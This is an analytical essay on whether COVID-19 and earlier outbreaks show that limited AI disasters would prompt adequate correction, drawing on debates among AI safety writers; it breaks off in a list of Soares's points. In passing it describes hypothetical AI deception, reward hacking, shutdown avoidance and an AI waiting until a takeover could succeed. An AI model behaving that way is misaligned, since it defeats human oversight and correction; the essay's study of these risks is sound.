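# COVID-19 as evidence on whether AI warning shots would prompt adequate correction

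## The warnings before COVID-19 and who acted on them, 2003 to 2020

COVID-19, a respiratory disease caused by a new coronavirus, appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019. By March 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted more than 7 million deaths. Two related coronaviruses had already caused deadly outbreaks since 2002, and officials in many countries had written plans and run exercises for a pandemic. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat this history as evidence on whether an early, limited AI disaster would push governments and companies to fix the problem before a far worse disaster occurred.

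A *warning shot* is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows a larger danger of the same kind is real. *Correction* means noticing a failure and changing practice, law or technology to prevent a worse one. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses the word more narrowly, for stopping an AI system that seeks power nobody meant it to have. *Misaligned AI* pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. In a *slow takeoff*, AI becomes very powerful over years, and weaker but already consequential systems come first. In a *fast takeoff*, the same change takes days to months and leaves little time to react. Warning shots matter most to people who expect a slow takeoff, because a slow takeoff leaves time to learn from them.

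In *COVID-19 & Catastrophic Risk* (April 2020), Gronlund asked experts why governments had not planned for a pandemic that researchers saw coming, and what that meant for other catastrophic risks. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna drew on governments' pandemic record that year in a debate about slow AI takeoff. Any lesson for AI depends on the claim that governments failed to plan for a pandemic that researchers foresaw, and that claim is partly right.

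### SARS and MERS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) began in China in November 2002. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) gives a final total of 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths, a fatality rate of 9.6 per cent. More than a fifth of the patients were health workers. The harm was very uneven:

| Place | Probable cases | Deaths | Imported cases | Health workers among the cases |
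|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (mainland) | 5,327 | 349 | n/a | 1,002 |
| Hong Kong | 1,755 | 299 | n/a | 386 |
| Taiwan | 346 | 37 | 21 | 68 |
| Canada | 251 | 43 | 5 | 109 |
| Singapore | 238 | 33 | 8 | 97 |
| United States | 27 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| South Korea | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Health authorities stopped SARS without a vaccine, an effective drug or a rapid test, by tracing and quarantining contacts and asking people to isolate at home. According to a report at the time by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), WHO announced on 5 July 2003 that all known transmission between people had stopped. SARS was easier to stop than COVID-19 would be, because patients passed it on mostly after they fell ill. Isolating people with symptoms does much to contain such a virus, but it is much less effective against one that spreads before symptoms appear.

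Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which people can catch from camels, was first identified in Saudi Arabia in 2012. Koh and Goh (2020), in *Occupational health responses to COVID-19*, put its fatality rate at 34 per cent. MERS had killed more than 850 people by March 2020, which at that rate implies about 2,500 cases. Nobody has eradicated it. In 2015 a traveller carried it to South Korea, where 186 people fell ill and 38 died, mostly through spread inside hospitals. The authorities quarantined about 17,000 people and screened travellers' temperatures at the border, and the outbreak ended.

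The main international response to SARS came in 2005, when WHO's member states rewrote the International Health Regulations, a treaty that now binds 196 countries. It obliges governments to build the capacity to detect, assess and respond to outbreaks, and to tell WHO about any emergency that might spread across borders. Binding law adopted after a scare is, on paper, the kind of correction at issue in the AI argument, but only a third of countries had the required capacities in 2018. That figure comes from *A World at Risk* (2019), the first annual report of the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel convened by WHO and the World Bank. The G7 governments had pledged at four meetings to help 76 countries build these capacities, but did not monitor the results.

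Research on coronavirus drugs and vaccines surged after SARS and then declined. Medical Xpress' *World failed to learn SARS lessons for coronavirus fight* (2020), an Agence France-Presse story from that March, quotes two virologists. Bruno Canard of France's National Centre for Scientific Research said that the EU programmes launched after SARS lost their funding in the 2008 financial crisis. Johan Neyts, president of the International Society for Antiviral Research, thought that steady work from 2003 could have produced a stockpiled drug for 250 to 300 million euros. Both men work in the field that would have received the money, and nobody can check whether steady work would have produced the drug. But in May 2020, as *Alternative Global Health Security Indexes for Risk Analysis of COVID-19* noted, there was still no safe and reliable vaccine against either SARS or MERS.

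Forgetfulness only partly explains that lapse. Clinical trials need patients, as Canard pointed out, and there were almost no SARS patients after the summer of 2003. Some institutions also remained interested. WHO put both viruses on its 2017 list of diseases in urgent need of research. The same year, several governments and foundations set up the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations to pay for vaccines against epidemic threats.

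### What the reports and exercises found, and what officials did next

*A World at Risk*, published by the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in September 2019, warned that a fast-moving respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. It also complained of "a cycle of panic and neglect". Governments had only about three months to act on the report before COVID-19 emerged, so it is a little unfair to cite it, as people often do, as the great unheeded warning. The report's review of earlier recommendations is better evidence. It found that governments and agencies had poorly implemented, or not implemented at all, many of the measures that expert panels recommended after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

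A month later the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms and general vulnerability. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had just tested its own capacity. Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise in August 2019, brought together 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists carried a new influenza out of China, and the planners expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, according to HuffPost. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that the department, which was supposed to lead the federal response, had no mechanism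 for giving tasks to other departments. It would also immediately need more than $10 billion in new funding. The country could not make enough vaccines, syringes or N95 masks, and would not be able to import them in a pandemic.

The covering message of that report is dated 9 December 2019, three weeks before WHO learned of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. No government could have built a mask industry in that time, though HuffPost, following the New York Times, faulted the Trump administration for doing little about the findings. A fairer complaint is that HHS designed the exercise around problems it had already faced in 2009 and again with Ebola and Zika. According to Pulse Uganda's *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, the planning went on many layers down in the bureaucracy and never got enough attention from Congress or the top of the executive branch. But in CNA's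 *How New Mexico Prepared for COVID-19*, two state officials describe how the exercise shaped their response.

Britain is a clearer test because it had more than three years to act on its warning. In October 2016, over 950 people from central government, the health service, local responders and six prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus. They simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic" and set out 22 detailed lessons. The agency wrote the report in 2017, but the government released it only after a leak.

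This finding reached ministers and senior officials. The health secretary had chaired one of the simulated crisis meetings. England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, told a conference in Doha that November that "we could not cope with the excess bodies", in remarks that the New Statesman later uncovered. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's statutory Covid-19 Inquiry, gives the fullest account of what came next. A ministerial committee discussed the exercise in February 2017 and never met again. A Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took over the work, fell two years behind, and did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while its staff prepared for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, after the first wave of deaths had peaked, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

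The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* gives a more favourable account, in which ministers accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on every one. Both accounts can be true, since starting on a recommendation does not mean finishing it. The government did complete some of the work, including a draft emergency bill and part of the planning for excess deaths. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the Inquiry that preparing for a no-deal Brexit had left the government "match fit", with about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Hallett says the programme would have missed its deadline even without Brexit.

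Cygnus covered only influenza and began in week seven, when the virus was already widespread, so the players never had to try to stop it. Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise held in February 2016, came closer to what happened with COVID-19. It simulated a MERS outbreak in England that grew to 50 cases and about 650 contacts. The participants asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak the year before, and the exercise ended with 12 actions, including a plan to scale up testing, a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation, and a briefing paper on South Korea. The Department of Health was responsible for allocating these actions but did not do so. Some went ahead in part. Nobody produced the briefing paper, and the department paused its separate work on East Asian quarantine methods to save staff time.

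### The places that had suffered before

After MERS, South Korea built up spare hospital beds for isolation and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing fast. It contained a second potential MERS outbreak in 2018, and in January 2020 it was finding and isolating COVID-19 cases almost immediately. Taiwan, which had experienced SARS, also expanded testing quickly, identified within days people who might have been exposed, quarantined them and restricted travel early. *The pursuit of equity in COVID-19 policy and policymaking*, a systematic review, reports that South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore all had emergency containment measures, surveillance systems and long campaigns that made wearing a mask normal. Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore backed isolation orders with heavy penalties.

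Britain had no equivalent. Its contact tracers had coped well with three imported Ebola cases, and after the Ebola epidemic England commissioned eight specialist beds for dangerous airborne infections. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, told the Inquiry that "large scale" in his agency's plans for such diseases meant a few hundred cases. The plans never included mass testing. According to *Why Asian Countries are Controlling the Pandemic Better Than the United States*, Spain and Italy had been cutting their health resources in the years before the pandemic, while the Asian countries that had lived through SARS and MERS had masks available from the start.

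*Global ecological analysis of COVID-19 mortality*, a 2022 comparison of "the East" with "the West", put Western mortality in 2020 at 114 times the Eastern rate. The paper attributes the lower Eastern rate to quick lockdowns in China, more tests per case in South Korea and early mask-wearing across most of Asia. It also found that older populations and obesity were associated with higher mortality, so policy does not explain the whole gap. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries*, a regression study from the same year, found better outcomes in countries that had been through SARS, as the theory predicts. But most of the places with serious SARS outbreaks are close together in East and Southeast Asia, so a variable for SARS experience will also capture whatever else those places have in common.

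Geography and state capacity may partly explain why Taiwan, Singapore, South Korea and Hong Kong did well. Taiwan and Singapore are islands, South Korea's only land border is shut, and Hong Kong has a handful of crossings, which makes it easier to screen arrivals. All four have capable administrations. Public trust is a more doubtful explanation, at least for Hong Kong, which entered 2020 after months of mass protest against its own government. Japan and New Zealand suggest that geography and state capacity helped even without much experience of similar outbreaks. Japan does not appear in WHO's table of SARS cases and, according to a 2021 review, *Factors Influencing Asia-Pacific Countries' Success Level in Curbing COVID-19*, had less experience of such outbreaks than its neighbours, yet it also did comparatively well at first. New Zealand, which had a single imported case of SARS, closed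 its borders in March 2020 and had very few deaths that year.

Canada, by contrast, was slow to act in 2020 even though SARS had killed 43 people there, more than in Taiwan or Singapore. A commission led by a judge, Archie Campbell, had also produced a huge report full of recommendations for the institutions that had failed. *Is 'Long Covid' similar to 'Long SARS'?* strongly recommends Campbell's report but describes the country as "not prepared for the Covid pandemic". One possible reason, though this is a guess, is that SARS in Canada was largely a Toronto outbreak, and an outbreak in one city does not necessarily lead a whole federation to reorganise. That would fit the pattern elsewhere.

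China suffered most from SARS and spent heavily afterwards on an early warning system for infectious disease. Manoj Harjani, in a June 2020 commentary for the Singapore think tank RSIS, suggested that the system's reliance on information gathered after diagnosis may have hampered it, since a new disease has no diagnosis yet. Hospitals also had a duty to report pneumonia of unknown cause, and it remains unclear why the early cases did not come to light that way. The weak point may have been incentives rather than technology. A government that reports an outbreak risks economic damage and stigma, and Hallett cites China's handling of SARS as an example of the resulting reluctance to report. The new system did not remove those risks. Once China's leaders acted, they suppressed the virus at home faster than almost any other government.

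The United States is sometimes cited as a further counterexample. *Why were some countries more successful than others*, a 2023 study, lists it as a country that did badly despite experience of SARS and MERS. But the country had only 27 imported cases and no deaths, which hardly counts as experience of being harmed. On that reading, the American result supports the idea that people learn from what hurts them.

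### Whether preparedness scores predicted anything

In early tests, countries with higher preparedness scores did not have fewer COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) examined the Index and the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment that WHO manages under the 2005 Regulations. It compared both scores with how soon each country detected its first case, up to 20 February 2020, and with deaths per million up to 1 July. The two scores correlated strongly with each other (r = 0.82) but only weakly with deaths (0.31 for the Index and 0.37 for the Evaluation), and countries with better scores tended to have slightly more deaths. Most later studies also judged that the Index had failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

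But the result depends heavily on the cutoff date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, confined the test to the major EU countries and the UK, which are roughly comparable in wealth and record-keeping. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (r = 0.52). The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020 and reversed by July 2021, to −0.55 for deaths per head and −0.74 for deaths per confirmed case. The sample is small, but the reversal makes sense if the Index measures what a country owns, such as laboratories, hospitals and the means to buy and deliver vaccines. Those assets matter more as a pandemic goes on. In February 2020, the outcome depended on whether a government would use them quickly, and no assessor had found a way to score that. Wealthy countries also have older populations and record their deaths more completely, which would make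 high scorers look worse in any worldwide comparison.

### Knowing and acting

Several places heeded the warnings before COVID-19, and in most of them people had died in an earlier outbreak. South Korea is the most persuasive evidence that this experience mattered, because its response to an outbreak abroad can be compared with its response to one at home. SARS barely affected the country in 2003, and its major reforms came after its government mishandled MERS in 2015, twelve years after Hong Kong and Taiwan had shown what a coronavirus could do. Britain observed South Korea's MERS outbreak from a distance and learned about as little from it as South Korea had learned from SARS. Suffering an outbreak did not guarantee the right reforms, as Canada and China show, and Japan and New Zealand did well without having suffered one.

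Being spared by one outbreak can even lead a country to underestimate the next. *An exploration of the political, social, economic and cultural factors*, a 2022 review, reports that many Western countries assumed the new virus would stay in Asia because SARS had. Hallett thinks the mild influenza pandemic of 2009 gave the British authorities a false sense of security. Harjani suspects that WHO was more hesitant in 2020 because it had been criticized for apparently overstating the 2009 pandemic.

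British and American records suggest that officials mostly failed to act on what they knew. They had written records of the main weaknesses, in Britain's case since 2017, but other work repeatedly delayed the repairs. Officials also lacked some knowledge. British planners focused on influenza, which they did not expect to stop, while their counterparts in East Asia believed that enough testing and isolation could stop a virus completely. No British exercise before 2020 tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Hallett accepts expert evidence that it would have been unreasonable to expect full readiness for an unknown virus on this scale. But a modest effort would have remedied much of the ignorance, and officials at Exercise Alice had asked for the relevant paper four years before the pandemic.

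## The 2020 debate over COVID-19 and slow AI takeoff

Within weeks of the first lockdowns, people who study existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) were drawing lessons from COVID-19. In March 2020, Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) saw the failure to prepare as a bad sign for a century in which such risks will grow. MichaelA (2020), in *What questions could COVID-19 provide evidence on*, invited research questions raised by the pandemic. One that came up was whether a society that learns from a pandemic also prepares for very different dangers, such as AI. Nick Beckstead had given some reason for doubt in 2015, when he remarked that people often cite the 1918 influenza when they argue for biosecurity, but that it did much less to alert people to nuclear weapons.

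### Krakovna's argument

*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020) made the most detailed comparison, in a LessWrong forum post that Krakovna labelled "fairly speculative". She used the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the recent rate, so even a slow takeoff would be a huge upheaval. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* reports that people still tend to think slow takeoff is safer, and mostly agrees, with some reservations.

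Krakovna listed three reasons to think a slow takeoff would be safer: institutions can learn from experience, act on warning signs, and agree in time that there is a serious problem. She argued that the pandemic had offered the same three opportunities and that most of the world's institutions had wasted them.

Her example of learning from experience was SARS. In a slow takeoff, the world has already had trouble with weaker systems when general AI (AI with roughly the range of human abilities) arrives, and SARS stood for those weaker systems in her analogy. Governments learned something from SARS, but the lessons did not work for COVID-19, which spread without symptoms and had, she wrote, higher virulence. If virulence means deadliness, the claim about virulence is wrong, since SARS was far deadlier to those who caught it. Symptomless spread is enough for the analogy, because it made the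 method that had stopped SARS ineffective. General AI might likewise differ from weaker systems in some way that makes the fixes that worked on them ineffective.

Krakovna pointed to the month or more of warning that Western governments had as they watched the epidemic spread in China. They could have bought protective equipment and built up testing in that time, but most did neither. Most had also failed to stockpile supplies despite years of expert warnings. These precautions were cheap, and the danger was widely recognised and easy to picture. She expected governments to do worse with general AI, where the danger is harder to picture and less well understood.

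Krakovna's example of late consensus was that people were still calling the virus "overblown" and "just like the flu" in March 2020. Anyone who wanted to act in time had to do so before there was agreement, and risk looking hysterical. She saw the same irony in AI, where people who dismiss the risk look like prudent sceptics and people who want early action seem to be panicking. The public might also see each new advance as "not real AI", so that there is no consensus until general AI is developed.

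Early opinion about the virus was mixed. *Did LessWrong call COVID-19 early* cites a poll from 24 to 26 January 2020 in which 37 per cent of Americans were already very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States. It also cites a New York Times headline of 2 February that experts thought a pandemic increasingly likely. If experts were saying so in the newspapers by then, the delay in February was due less to a lack of consensus than to governments not acting on what experts told them.

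Krakovna concluded that a slow takeoff might be little safer than a fast one if institutions do not become more competent before developers build general AI. She could imagine rapid change eliminating bad institutions and leaving better ones, but also growing chaos as old institutions fail faster than anyone can replace them. South Korea and Taiwan did use their warnings, which is consistent with her claim about "most" institutions. Their example offers limited reassurance, because she thought success in a slow takeoff would depend on large-scale coordination, which a few well-run countries cannot supply alone.

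Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, commented that he did not share even the conditional hope. He expected AI risk to become politicised, and dangerous AI systems to find human "allies" who would obstruct any effective response. He therefore thought that making institutions more competent would have to include deep reform of democratic politics, which somebody would already have done if it were easy. Krakovna agreed that this was very hard. She suggested that a slow takeoff might supply powerful AI tools for improving institutions, but she did not put much weight on this.

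In the same exchange, Dai and Krakovna both used the pandemic mainly to illustrate an opinion of institutions that they already held. Dai said that he had been pessimistic before COVID-19 and that it had only filled in the details of how institutions were likely to fail. Krakovna called the response a "minor update" to her view of AI risk and only mildly surprising.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarised the post in his Alignment Newsletter in June 2020 and agreed that governments could have handled COVID-19 better. But he thought a slow takeoff would differ from the pandemic in three ways, which he explained at more length in a comment under the post.

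One difference was that COVID-19 brought problems nobody had recent experience of, such as those in supply chains, whereas Shah expected the underlying causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI systems became more powerful. He thought the effects would change a great deal and become harder to contain, but people could study the causes in weaker systems and fix them there. A LessWrong user called Raemon found this extraordinary, given that powerful AI has no precedent at all. Shah replied that he was comparing COVID-19 with the situation about two years before the "point of no return", when people would already have had plenty of experience with fairly capable systems.

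Raemon also denied that novelty explained the failures of 2020, arguing that the problems were well understood. The US Food and Drug Administration had hampered the expansion of testing. Hospitals did not start reusing protective equipment when it was clear that they would soon have to, and governments waited three weeks to declare lockdowns after simple arithmetic had shown the need. Shah agreed that this counted against his argument from novelty and edited his original comment to say so.

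Shah still thought that some of the difficulties had been new, such as the mask shortage. He guessed that in past epidemics, a country short of masks could buy them from a country without the disease. Krakovna replied that anyone who expected a global respiratory pandemic could have predicted the shortage. The American government had done so in its Crimson Contagion exercise. Shah's other example, that American officials struggled to decide what a stay-at-home order should cover, is better evidence of a new difficulty. British planners had not rehearsed a lockdown either.

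A commenter separately challenged the other half of the argument, that the causes of misalignment will not change much. The commenter doubted that weak systems would display every problem in advance, and imagined an AI that has learned to value humans and then discovers that the world consists of atoms, so that it is no longer obvious what its values refer to. If people can only solve problems after meeting them, the commenter thought, the default expectation should be doom. Shah answered that it depends on what counts as meeting a problem. His example was an AI trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which could get stuck going round in circles for turbo boosts and never finish the race. Shah argued that someone who treats this as a fact about one level of one game has learned almost nothing, while someone who treats it as a case of AI systems failing to benefit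 people has met the whole alignment problem, and solving that would solve everything. He did not know how to take the disagreement further. Krakovna had raised the same difficulty about SARS, which health officials could have read as a lesson about that virus or about coronaviruses in general. The narrower reading did not help them much in 2020.

Shah also argued that AI would allow more time to respond than COVID-19 did. Most institutions acted on COVID-19 within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus, but it would be fast enough in a slow takeoff, where he expected there to be several years to make the important decisions. He cautioned, however, that AI would probably have no distinct crisis to speed decisions up, and that warning signs might not lead to action aimed at existential risk in particular.

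The caveat weakens the argument more than Shah allowed. Governments moved within two months because people were dying and hospitals were filling up. Without that pressure, Britain had gone years without fully implementing most of the lessons of Exercise Cygnus. If AI gives governments years but no crisis, the better guide to what they will do is their record before 2020, when they also had time to prepare.

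The last difference was prevention, where Shah's argument was stronger. He said that he would be pessimistic too if the plan were to notice powerful AI systems failing and then mobilise institutions against them. He hoped instead that people would learn from the failures of weaker systems and never deploy a dangerous one. Nobody decides whether a new virus appears, so with pandemics the work is mostly limiting the damage. Krakovna objected that people can also prevent pandemics, by reducing contact with wild animals that carry viruses and by tightening laboratory biosecurity. Shah agreed that such measures lower the odds, though not to zero. He was unsure whether the world had been especially negligent about them, given what people knew before COVID-19. Later arguments over gain-of-function research bear directly on that question.

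But prevention at the source works only if every developer capable of building a dangerous system holds back. Raemon expected several companies to have similar technology two years before the decisive moment. Some would be as cautious as New Zealand or Singapore had been with the virus, and others would lack the political will to slow down. Another commenter thought this could make a slow takeoff more dangerous than a fast one. In a fast takeoff, the first powerful AI might gain an unassailable lead, which is good if it is aligned (pursues the aims people intended). In a slow takeoff, a lead matters less, and aligned systems may have disadvantages that misaligned rivals avoid. Institutions would then have to prevent misaligned systems, or shut them down quickly, for long enough to let aligned ones get ahead. This would be much closer to containing an epidemic than to Shah's picture of careful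 developers fixing faults in advance.

Shah had more faith in the people who would do this work. His impression of people in AI governance did not match the description of regulators reaching for whatever tool justified their jobs, and he distrusted any theory that implied small groups working full time on a problem are hugely irrational by their own standards. His stated confidence in institutions was still modest. He would defend the claim that they work well enough to keep the probability of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80 per cent, and probably below 50. He reasoned that people could agree not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible.

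Shah also observed that humanity had cut deaths from COVID-19 to a fraction of what they could have been. Someone who predicts the response to AI purely from the response to the pandemic should therefore expect people to prevent the worst effects but suffer some pretty bad ones, far short of extinction. Shah did not accept this reasoning. He offered it in reply to people who list civilisation's failures and infer that alignment will fail too, because such crude reasoning supports the opposite conclusion just as well.

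### Which takeoff a pandemic resembles

A commenter called Matthew, probably the Matthew Barnett whose *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) had appeared that February, rejected the comparison between COVID-19 and a slow takeoff because he thought the pandemic looked more like a fast one. The virus was dormant until early 2020 and then suddenly everywhere, whereas a slow takeoff is defined by AI systems gradually becoming more capable all over the world. He also thought that the effects of AI would be as obvious as those of cars. By contrast, it had taken months of careful data analysis to establish that COVID-19 was worse than seasonal flu, and the disease mainly killed old people, whose deaths alarm the public less than they should.

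Another commenter, Ben, replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had all come within the previous two decades, and that Bill Gates had been publicly warning of a pandemic. In Ben's view, COVID-19 would be a good model of fast takeoff only if the world had never seen an epidemic of this kind.

Krakovna replied that she had begun her draft with an analogy to a "medium" takeoff lasting months, and still thought it fit how governments responded during 2020, once the threat was apparent. She compared slow takeoff to the general level of readiness for a coronavirus before 2020. This distinction largely answers Matthew's objection about speed, because SARS came seventeen years before COVID-19. It also makes the late lockdowns and muddled advice of March 2020 weak evidence about slow takeoff, although one of Krakovna's examples, the month that Western governments wasted, comes from that period.

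She conceded more on gradual growth. AI systems would become steadily more capable, while epidemics do not become steadily more severe, and she counted this difference as a reason for optimism about AI. She was "not very confident" in the parallel with people who had dismissed the virus. But she doubted that visible economic effects would make people expect far more powerful systems soon. If every home had a robot, some people would take the risks of general AI more seriously, and others would point out that their robot was not trying to take over the world.

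### How many people a warning shot must convince

Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as a warning shot, which people had begun discussing separately before Krakovna's post. On 26 March 2020, *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) defined one as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI. Kokotajlo then set "substantial" at more than half of those who were sceptical or dismissive at the time. His example was an AI that tries to take over the world and gets no further than North Korea. He thought such events unlikely, because few systems would be capable enough to frighten people but too weak to succeed, and a system in that range would probably realise that it would fail, and so wait.

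One reply called this a high bar, which COVID-19 would probably not clear as a warning of existential risk from pandemics. By a more ordinary standard, the commenter expected plenty of warning shots, such as AI employees that embezzle, AI assistants that threaten their users, and AI soldiers that desert. Whether these helped would depend on how broadly people generalised from them. Developers might eliminate each visible kind of failure and be left with only the failures of patient, deceptive AIs. Kokotajlo agreed that smaller events might convince a tenth of the sceptics, and that a series of them could have as much effect as one big shock and was much more likely.

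Kokotajlo thought it was too early to conclude that COVID-19 had failed as a warning. If it killed millions, he wrote, most people would see the incompetence behind those deaths and support more money for preparedness. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* estimates that it killed 15 to 35 million people, but finds that society has done surprisingly little to prevent the next pandemic. Kokotajlo may still have been right about public opinion. Voters can easily agree that preparedness deserves more money, but agreement does not always lead to action, as with the British ministers who had agreed with the findings of Exercise Cygnus.

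A later post, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, set a bar closer to action, requiring that more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. It cited a study involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which people who disagreed about AI risk said what would change their minds. If evaluators found an AI that could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown, the sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent. A run of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise it only to 0.25 per cent. The post suggested that the sceptics may have been counting on a strong public reaction to make AI safer afterwards, but cast doubt on that hope by asking, "Did the government prepare for the next covid?" If so, their estimate rose so little because they expected society to correct the problem,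 and counting how many sceptics changed their minds would not reveal that expectation.

Definitions of this kind have another drawback, which a commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* called vicious circularity. If an event is a warning shot only when it convinces people, then the claim that a warning shot would convince them is true by definition. Defining a warning shot by what it reveals about a larger danger avoids this problem and leaves open how people will react. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that the reaction depends on work done beforehand, since people who don't understand what a disaster means will be confused by it, blame something else or get used to it. The example of East Asian governments in January 2020 supports this. They saw the same reports from Wuhan as everyone else, but they had learned from SARS and MERS how to interpret them.

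### Looking back from the Omicron wave

Krakovna revisited her post after the Omicron variant had spread, and still endorsed the analogy. Most of her new examples showed governments repeating mistakes. Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to "cancel Christmas", although they knew that early lockdowns work much better. Canada and Britain responded to Omicron with travel bans when it was already spreading at home. Agreement on masks and airborne transmission had taken a long time, and staff in many buildings were still disinfecting surfaces, which hardly mattered for transmission. She added that the pandemic's possible laboratory origin made it a warning about gain-of-function research, but she knew of no significant new initiative on such research.

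But Krakovna also believed that governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her hope that institutions get better with practice, at least at handling warnings similar to ones they have met before. Limited AI disasters might teach them in the same way. This is the most hopeful point in either of her pieces, and it fits what South Korea did after MERS. It is thinly supported, though, because she offered no measurements, and the Omicron travel bans were quick measures that she herself considered useless.

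*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a 2022 post meant to account for the whole pandemic, used the kind of reasoning that Shah had declined to rely on. Its author set aside the details of AI, asked how humanity usually responds to a crisis, and predicted the median outcome. The author therefore argued for discounting both utopia and extinction, along with any plan that needs unusual competence, such as a ban on general AI. The post predicted that general AI, once built, would stay, as COVID-19 had, even after millions of deaths, and that people would get by on partial, improvised fixes amid misinformation and political quarrels. The author rated governments about as low as Krakovna did, but still concluded that the AI safety community was almost certainly too worried.

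A commenter asked what follows if the median outcome is that everyone dies, and described two possible worlds. In one, partly aligned AI leads to a good future with 48 per cent probability and a bad one with 49 per cent, and the risk of extinction is 1 per cent. In the other, misaligned AI kills everyone, or does worse, with 97 per cent probability. Advice to plan for the median is useless to someone who does not know which world they are in. Past crises cannot settle the question, because humanity had to survive all of them for anyone to be here to work out the median.

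## Gain-of-function research as the test case, 2021 to 2026

In 2020, Krakovna and Shah treated SARS as the warning and COVID-19 as the disaster that governments should have been ready for. From 2021, several writers on AI risk treated COVID-19 as the warning and asked whether it would lead to a ban on gain-of-function research, laboratory work that makes a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. Shah's objection that nobody decides whether a new virus appears does not apply to this comparison with AI, because scientists and their funders decide whether to make a virus more dangerous.

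### Carlsmith's doubts about warning shots

In April 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, drafted a report on existential risk from AI systems that seek power. He multiplied the probabilities of six claims to get about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070, which Shah's Alignment Newsletter described as a lower bound. Carlsmith used "warning shot" to mean a case in which a fairly weak system seeks power in ways nobody intended, and people notice and stop it. Some people expected such cases to prompt an adequate response as long as AI progressed gradually. Carlsmith thought this was too optimistic, for three reasons.

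Developers may recognise a problem and still fail to solve it. If they penalise a system for lying, for example, they may only teach it to avoid the lies they can detect. Warnings may also become rarer as systems improve, because a more capable system can predict which misbehaviour people would catch, and developers might then believe they had fixed the earlier problems. Even if everyone knew that the available techniques were inadequate, some developers would go ahead because they thought the risk was small or accepted it for profit or power. More cautious competitors would then feel pressure to follow.

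Carlsmith compared this last problem to climate change, not COVID-19. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at a high level by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Yet the problem was still getting worse in 2021. He acknowledged that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause.

He also gave examples of restraint. Nuclear accidents had helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, which may have left the world worse off overall. Fewer countries had built nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and scientists had mostly refrained from human cloning for ethical reasons. He thought frightening AI failures might likewise lead to recalls, new laws, treaties, or even worldwide bans on some kinds of system.

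### Soares's argument

Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies AI risk, thought 5 per cent was much too low. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave a figure of at least 77 per cent. He doubted that there would be many large warning shots, because an AI that could do a trillion dollars' worth of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone. He also expected people to squander any that did occur, as he thought they were squandering COVID-19. He developed this argument in a post in October 2022, and he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, restated it in 2025. It goes roughly as follows:

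1. COVID-19 was an enormous warning about biological risks. It cost trillions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.
2. Banning gain-of-function research would be far easier than restraining AI. The research has doubtful benefits, only a handful of academics defend it, and much of the money is public. AI has obvious benefits and huge businesses behind it, and the argument that it could be catastrophic is more abstract.
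3. Governments did not ban gain-of-function research.
4. People should therefore not expect governments to manage the harder correction after a warning about AI.

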